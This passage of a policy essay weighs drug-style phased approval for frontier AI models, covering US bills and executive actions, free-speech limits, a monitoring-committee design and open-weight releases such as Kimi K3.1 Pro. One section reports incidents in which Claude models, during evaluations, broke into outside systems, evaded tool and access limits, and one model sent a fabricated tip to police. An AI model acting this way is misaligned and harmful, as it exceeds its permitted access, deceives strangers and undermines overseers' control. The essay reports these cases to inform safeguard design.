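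The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed in the House by July. It could become the first comprehensive US framework for overseeing the most advanced AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. He also hoped to add rules on containing models in response to the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

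The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) mentions the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems of restricting models. Neither is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

### Objections to the White House's approach

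In an article for Just Security, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objected that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer "who would rather not be bound". It argued that cybersecurity is the best field for a compulsory test, because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. As with other capability tests, though, a model's success in exploiting a flaw is a stronger reason to block it than failure is to approve it.

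The government soon showed that it could bind an unwilling developer through export controls. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the result potentially worse than an FDA for AI. He dislikes FDA-style approval, which he expects to lead to political favouritism and capture by large companies. But an agency created by Congress at least has to give public reasons, decide on technical grounds and allow appeals. A developer that gives in to informal pressure gets none of these protections.

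The progressive Center for American Progress agrees with much of this. It accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it does not trust an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". It also imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats.

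To prevent such abuses, the Center wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override to apply whatever legal power officials use. Otherwise, a new law could contain these protections but leave export controls as they are, and officials could avoid the protections by sending another letter like the one in June.

A congressional override would be a weak check on a president who restricts an AI release. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. Both chambers have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. In 2019, Congress voted to end Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override the veto. Having restrictions expire unless Congress renews them would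 be a stronger check, because the president would need Congress's support to continue them.

The Federation of American Scientists has a narrower objection, which is that Executive Order 14409 has the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. If the standard is badly designed, nobody outside the process can notice. The Federation proposes that outside assessors check models against the standard, with officials still making the final decision.

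De Mooy thinks the government could publish the standard while keeping its tests secret. For decades, export rules stated how strong an encryption product had to be before it needed a licence, while the government kept its methods for assessing products secret. Officials could likewise publish the abilities that lead to a review, so a developer could predict whether its next model would need one. De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of five written decisions: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

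De Mooy and Khan disagree about whether a model should be released automatically when the government misses its review deadline. De Mooy would allow the release unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Khan regards automatic release as the central flaw in OpenAI's plan. De Mooy is mainly worried that officials will delay a model for political reasons, while Khan is mainly worried that they will have too few staff to find a real danger. Allowing the agency a single extension of, say, 30 days would address much of both concerns if it had to publish its reasons and go to court for any further delay.

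### Free speech

The First Amendment may limit any licensing requirement for AI models, because developers write code and models produce text. US courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", in which officials prevent speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would endanger national security.

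The Court has allowed some advance review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down a state's system for censoring films and explained what a constitutional system would need. The censor has to go to court and prove the case, any ban before the ruling has to be brief, and the court has to decide promptly. ARI's 72-hour order closely matches these conditions. The June letter to Anthropic did not meet them, because it applied "until further notice" and left it to others to sue.

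It is unclear whether courts would apply such strict conditions to AI. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the full court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide it. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but that the government may still regulate what code does if the government's reasons are strong enough.

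A rule about whether a model can break into computers has a fair chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, because it concerns what the model does. The government would still need clear standards, since courts dislike permit systems that leave everything to an official's discretion. A rule about what a model may say on politics would be much harder to defend. ARI's list of risks includes "harmful manipulation", such as foreign influence campaigns. That is probably the part of its plan most open to a free-speech challenge, because officials would have to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

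The Center for American Progress fears that officials could use informal pressure, secretly demanding changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But a developer that quietly agrees to such a demand is unlikely to sue, and its users may never find out.

The free-speech claim may be strongest for open weights, because publishing them resembles publishing code. A court might decide that weights are more like a machine than a book, because nobody can read them. If it does not, the government will have the most legal trouble stopping open-weight releases, the only kind it cannot reverse.

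### Could a monitoring committee work for AI?

A data monitoring committee sees a drug trial's results as they come in and checks them against rules the researchers wrote in advance. An AI version could have about five members, including specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and statistics. They would receive reports of confirmed misuse, new jailbreaks and compromised accounts, along with figures on wrongly blocked requests. They should also hear directly from victims, because Hugging Face knew about its break-in before OpenAI had made the connection.

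Some of the access such a committee would need already exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access like that of its employees. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators are supposed to verify that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and they could supply a committee with evidence. A committee would add a rule, fixed in advance, for which results should stop a release.

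Suppose a model normally has two confirmed cases of serious misuse a week, and the committee checks the count every week for 26 weeks. If cases occur independently at a steady rate, the committee can calculate how different thresholds would perform:

| Cases in one week that trigger action | Chance of a false alarm in 26 weeks | Chance of catching a rise to 8 cases a week in its first week |
|---|---|---|
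| 6 | 35% | 81% |
| 7 | 11% | 69% |
| 8 | 3% | 55% |

With a threshold of eight, there is still only about a 9% chance that the rise would go unnoticed for three weeks. The right threshold depends on what the committee does when it is reached. A threshold of six might be reasonable if the committee only asks the developer to send more risky requests to a weaker model, but taking a product away from millions of people should require stronger evidence.

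One confirmed case of a model helping someone build a biological weapon should be enough to stop access, just as one case of a rare, severe skin reaction in a drug trial can be enough to raise suspicion about the drug. Because counting cases is the wrong method for the worst harms, the committee needs a separate list of single events that require immediate action, and members who can meet within hours.

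The data would also be much worse than in a drug trial. There is no control group, so the committee would have to compare misuse with that of an earlier model. Developers also detect only some misuse, so the count may rise when a developer improves its monitoring, even if the model has become safer, and a developer that monitors less carefully would appear to have fewer problems. The committee should therefore have outsiders send fake malicious requests and measure how many the developer detects. If the detection rate doubles, a doubling of confirmed cases would not suggest that misuse has increased.

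If the developer publishes the exact threshold, a rival could stage enough misuse to shut the model down. The developer could instead give the regulator the full rule before the release, publish a summary, and disclose the rest once the committee has acted on it.

Such a committee would answer the Federation of American Scientists' objection fairly well. A regulator would approve the rule, and the committee would apply it. The regulator should also appoint the members or choose them at random from an approved list, since a developer would be tempted to pick friendly ones. Londoño's complaint about arbitrary standards would also be weaker, because the developer would know before the launch what could stop the model. But officials could still favour some companies through the members they chose or the weak rules they approved.

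A committee would not satisfy NYU Stern's objection if companies could choose whether to have one, because a reckless developer would choose not to. Congress would have to require a committee for every sufficiently capable model and decide what happens when a developer rejects its advice. It could, for example, let the regulator issue an order like ARI's based on the committee's recommendation. The model would go offline immediately, and the government would have 72 hours to take the case to court. This would also provide the judicial review that the Center for American Progress wants, and the judge could examine the committee's written reasons.

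Even a compulsory committee would receive no usage data from people running their own copies of an open-weight model. It could review only evidence from earlier, when the developer hosted the model.

Another weakness is that the committee's rules alone would not protect a developer from a shutdown like the one in June. A committee that had examined Amazon's report would probably have found that weaker models could do the same things and let Fable 5 stay online, but the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter. Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls against models already on sale, or at least require officials who overrule the committee to defend their reasons in court.

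## Where the comparison with drugs fails

Even a committee with good rules and real powers would depend on conditions that drug regulators can mostly take for granted. Carpenter and Ezell list them: the regulator can say what the product is and who makes it, established tests measure the product's risks, and the regulator can see whether a company has run those tests and can keep unapproved products off the market. In 2024 they thought AI might not yet meet these conditions, but they did not claim it never could.

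The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes the main case for borrowing from drug law. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose AI models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category, which includes pacemakers. It found that the models were at least as complex as these devices and more novel. It recommended requiring approval before sale, with the burden of proof on the developer.

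Most differences between drugs and AI models call for redesigned phases. Open weights are a more serious problem, because once a capable model's weights are public, the developer can no longer control access to the model in later phases.

### A model that keeps changing

A drug that passes Phase 3 is normally the same molecule that entered Phase 1. An AI developer can change its model every few weeks by training it further, giving it new tools or adjusting its safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell add that other businesses can also change a model's risks by fine-tuning it (training it a little more for their own purposes) or connecting it to other software. These changes make it hard for a regulator to tell when it is looking at a new product. They also make evidence harder to pool. The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but Anthropic has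 replaced Fable 5 twice since June, so its users have not all been using the same model.

Further training can greatly increase a model's abilities, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows initial training on huge amounts of data. The score on one of the company's coding tests rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a much bigger rise, from 33.3% to 81%, on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A regulator that watched only the coding score would have expected a minor update.

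But drugs and devices change too, and regulators have rules for that. A company changing how it makes an approved drug needs the FDA's permission for a major change, must notify the agency of a moderate one, and can describe a minor one in its annual report. Since 2022, US law has also let device makers get a plan for future changes approved, so they don't need a new application for each change it covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted something similar for AI, with developers documenting the changes they planned or could foresee.

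Such a plan needs a rule for when a change is too big. The maker of a generic drug can usually show that its copy is equivalent to the original by measuring how much of each reaches the blood, without repeating the large trials. An AI developer could likewise give the same hacking tasks to the updated model and the last fully evaluated version, and repeat the full evaluation if the update might be much better at them. Suppose both versions have a true success rate of 33%, and the developer wants a 90% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, a rise of more than 10 percentage points. The developer would then need about 380 tasks per version, which is feasible if a program can mark the results. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fail this check. Each update should be compared with the fully evaluated version, not with the previous update, to avoid biocreep, in which small changes add up over successive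 comparisons.

Approval would also have to cover more than the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a regulator that approved "the model" would approve both the restricted version and the public one. FDA approval covers a particular dose, form and use of a drug, and an AI regulator could similarly specify the safeguards, tools and permitted users.

Frequent updates would even give a regulator some leverage. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies have a strong reason to behave well with the FDA, because their future profits depend on its later decisions. A developer that updates its model every few months would soon need the regulator's goodwill again.

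### One user and many victims

The number of people who take a drug usually limits how many it can injure. A trial with 100 patients will rarely hurt more than 100 people. But one person using a model with dangerous capabilities might shut down a chain of hospitals or start an epidemic. Carpenter and Ezell describe the risk from such models as potentially "highly diffusive and contagious".

This affects what a small first stage can achieve. Take an invented drug and an invented AI model that both harm, on average, one person for every 1,000 users. The drug does so through common, small incidents and the model through very rare disasters:

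| | Drug | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident per user | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| People harmed per incident | 1 | 100,000 |
| Expected number harmed with 100 users | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any incident with 100 users | About 10% | 1 in a million |
| Expected number harmed with 100 million users | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Limiting the number of users reduces expected harm equally in both cases, but with the model it only makes a disaster less likely, without making it any smaller. A small first stage also gives almost no warning of the model's danger. A trial of the drug in 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, but if a million people used the model, there would be a 99% chance that nothing happened. Choosing trustworthy first users makes the warning even weaker.

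Drug regulators have experience with products whose harm can spread. Oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can pass to other people and occasionally regains its strength. When researchers first tested two new versions in people, in Antwerp in 2017, the 30 volunteers lived for 28 days in a purpose-built containment unit to keep the virus from getting out. Countries began using one of these vaccines against outbreaks in 2021, at first under strict monitoring, then more widely after a review of the early safety data. The researchers could learn about the risk without waiting for cases of paralysis, by checking whether the virus that volunteers shed had mutated in dangerous ways.

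AI developers could look for early signs in the same way. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers and the businesses that use their models to report near misses as well as incidents. A developer might report, for example, that it had closed the account of a user who was halfway through planning an attack. Many such cases would be a reason to delay wider access, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

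Dangers nobody has thought of are harder to prepare for. Toxicologists know from long experience to watch the liver, but AI evaluators have no comparable list of warning signs for a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the most important obstacle to drug-style approval. They compare AI testing with the stress tests that, before the 2008 financial crisis, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

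Drug regulation started with similar gaps. A 1906 US law let the government act against drugs already on sale but not block new ones. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, partly in response to crises. AI regulators could learn from experience too, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI harms may create conditions that are hard to escape. Regulators should therefore learn as much as possible from small incidents, several of which occurred in the past year.

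### Danger before the first phase

Unlike a failed drug on a shelf, an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the public versions' safeguards.

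Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or one in every 47,000. A failure this rare would probably not appear in a few hundred test runs, but developers now run enough tests that one is likely to happen. The search missed the fourth case, which dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

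On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour, some of it on websites run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal.

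Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip through a Philadelphia police form. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that was already on sale, so the case is little evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it shows that testing even a weak model can affect strangers.

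These incidents are a strong objection to any system that begins at release. Evaluators have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so a safety test can be one of the most dangerous things anyone does with the model. A review that starts when the model is nearly ready to launch, as the White House's reportedly does, comes after much of this testing.

Drug law offers little help here because its rules for laboratory studies are mainly meant to make the data reliable. The rules for laboratories that hold dangerous germs are a better precedent. A US laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus must register with the government, accept inspections and submit its staff to security checks, whether or not it plans to sell anything.

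Anthropic has already made some changes of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It had relied mostly on the configuration of the test environment, and concluded that it also needed explicit limits in the instructions, checks that a supposedly sealed environment is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene in real time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that teams reassigned to this work had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual jobs. In October, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

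The October measure resembles a clinical hold, because testing with internet access can resume only once Anthropic has fixed the problem. But Anthropic imposed the hold on itself and will decide when to lift it. A regulator could add a phase before Phase 1, requiring a developer or outside evaluator to show that its test environment is secure before it runs a dangerous model without safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal that developers notify regulators before large training runs would be a step towards this.

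Inspecting companies from the inside requires enough staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while CAISI has about 30 staff. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than banks, so even a few hundred inspectors would make a big difference.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of control

Approval works for drugs partly because most patients want approved drugs. Carpenter and Ezell describe health insurance as a de facto regulator, since a product normally has to be on an official list before an insurer will pay for it. The legal market is much larger than the market for unapproved products. An attacker, by contrast, wants a model without safeguards or monitoring. Unapproved supply is therefore a side issue for the FDA but could be the main problem for an AI regulator.

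Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. According to Constantin, Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws gave these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
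| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the model would have gained about 57 points over Kimi K3, so removing the material prevented only a sixth of the improvement. By Moonshot's standard, the cuts still worked, because the released model stayed below one that people could already download. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model on the kind of material Moonshot left out, and may recover some of the lost ability.

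Three months earlier, a joint test of Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes had been fairly reassuring (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so its limited skill was the main protection.

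That protection did not last. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June, and less than five months later anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about as good at attacking simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests of both models on three new networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

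The comparison with phased trials fails for open weights because phased trials depend on someone being able to refuse the next phase, and no one can do that once the weights are public. The closest precedents are releases of living things. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus at a quarantined site on Wardang Island. The virus reached the mainland that October and was already spreading there when the government approved its use across the country the following year.

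A regulator could still require checks before a model's weights are published. Moonshot released the weights 12 days after launching the model on its own service, and a regulator could require a gap of several months, along with tests on a version retrained to be as dangerous as possible. The delay would postpone the benefits of open weights, which AISI points out let people run a model privately, adapt it to their needs and do safety research. The bigger difficulty is that the requirement would have to apply wherever a capable developer works, and even the US framework reportedly places no restrictions on open models after release.

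Axios reported that the US government has considered other tools, including a rule that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule might protect the companies' customers, but it would not affect a criminal who already had a copy. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that sites such as Hugging Face remove harmful models. Removal would make a model harder to find, but people could still share copies.

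International rules might eventually help. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation was long weaker than American regulation but moved towards the US standard, so countries do not always compete by lowering their standards. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and a common rule for AI would not protect people from models whose weights were already public when it took effect. Against those models, governments and companies have to rely on repairing software and catching attackers.

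### Months instead of years

Human trials of a drug take six or seven years, but AI developers have much less time before others catch up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with earlier closed models. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest the gap has broadly held since then.

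The best closed models are also improving quickly. In April, only one model had ever completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released to the public only in July, never did. If a trial took years, attackers would have moved on to better models long before it finished.

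Drug trials can be much faster in an emergency. Moderna gave its Covid-19 vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised emergency use nine months later. The company overlapped the trial phases and manufactured doses before it had the results. The FDA still wanted at least two months of follow-up for half the volunteers, because side effects take time to appear.

Most AI tests do not depend on slow biological processes. A developer could give the government access to a model for 30 days, then give vetted users access for nine weeks, the length of Glasswing's first stage. The two stages would take about three months, or half of a six-month lead, and leave time for an uplift trial. The fast pace of AI development is therefore a reason to prepare tests in advance, but it does not rule out releasing models in stages.

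Releasing first and testing later has worked badly for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI developer that finished a promised test even a few months late might already have replaced the model.

Repairing software flaws is harder to speed up than evaluating models. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, maintainers had repaired only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them in open-source software. Some people who download the model may be able to find the rest. Defenders would have gained more from extra engineers than from faster evaluations.

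A restriction does less good once rivals catch up, so it should come with a rule for when to review it. For instance, the rule could require a review when an independent tester finds that an open model performs as well as the restricted one on tests chosen in advance. AISI's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro would trigger such a review of the cybersecurity restrictions on Mythos 5. The result would not justify lifting them automatically, because three simulated networks cover only some kinds of attack, and a model of nearly three trillion parameters is expensive to run. It also would not justify relaxing the restrictions on biology, which AISI did not test.

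A developer can train its next model while testers examine the last, so delaying a release need not slow its research, though some officials worry that any delay would let China catch up. Early release may even help rivals. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 was good at general tasks but weak at hacking, since Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked answers that could have taught it advanced attacks. If that explanation is right, the safeguards slowed a competitor as well as attackers, but it is speculative, and Moonshot greatly improved its model's hacking ability within three months anyway.

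A developer that delays a release loses customers if its rivals do not wait. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some releases and paused some training, but neither is stopping. A waiting period for every US developer would remove this disadvantage among them, but the Chinese company Moonshot could still publish its next model at any time.
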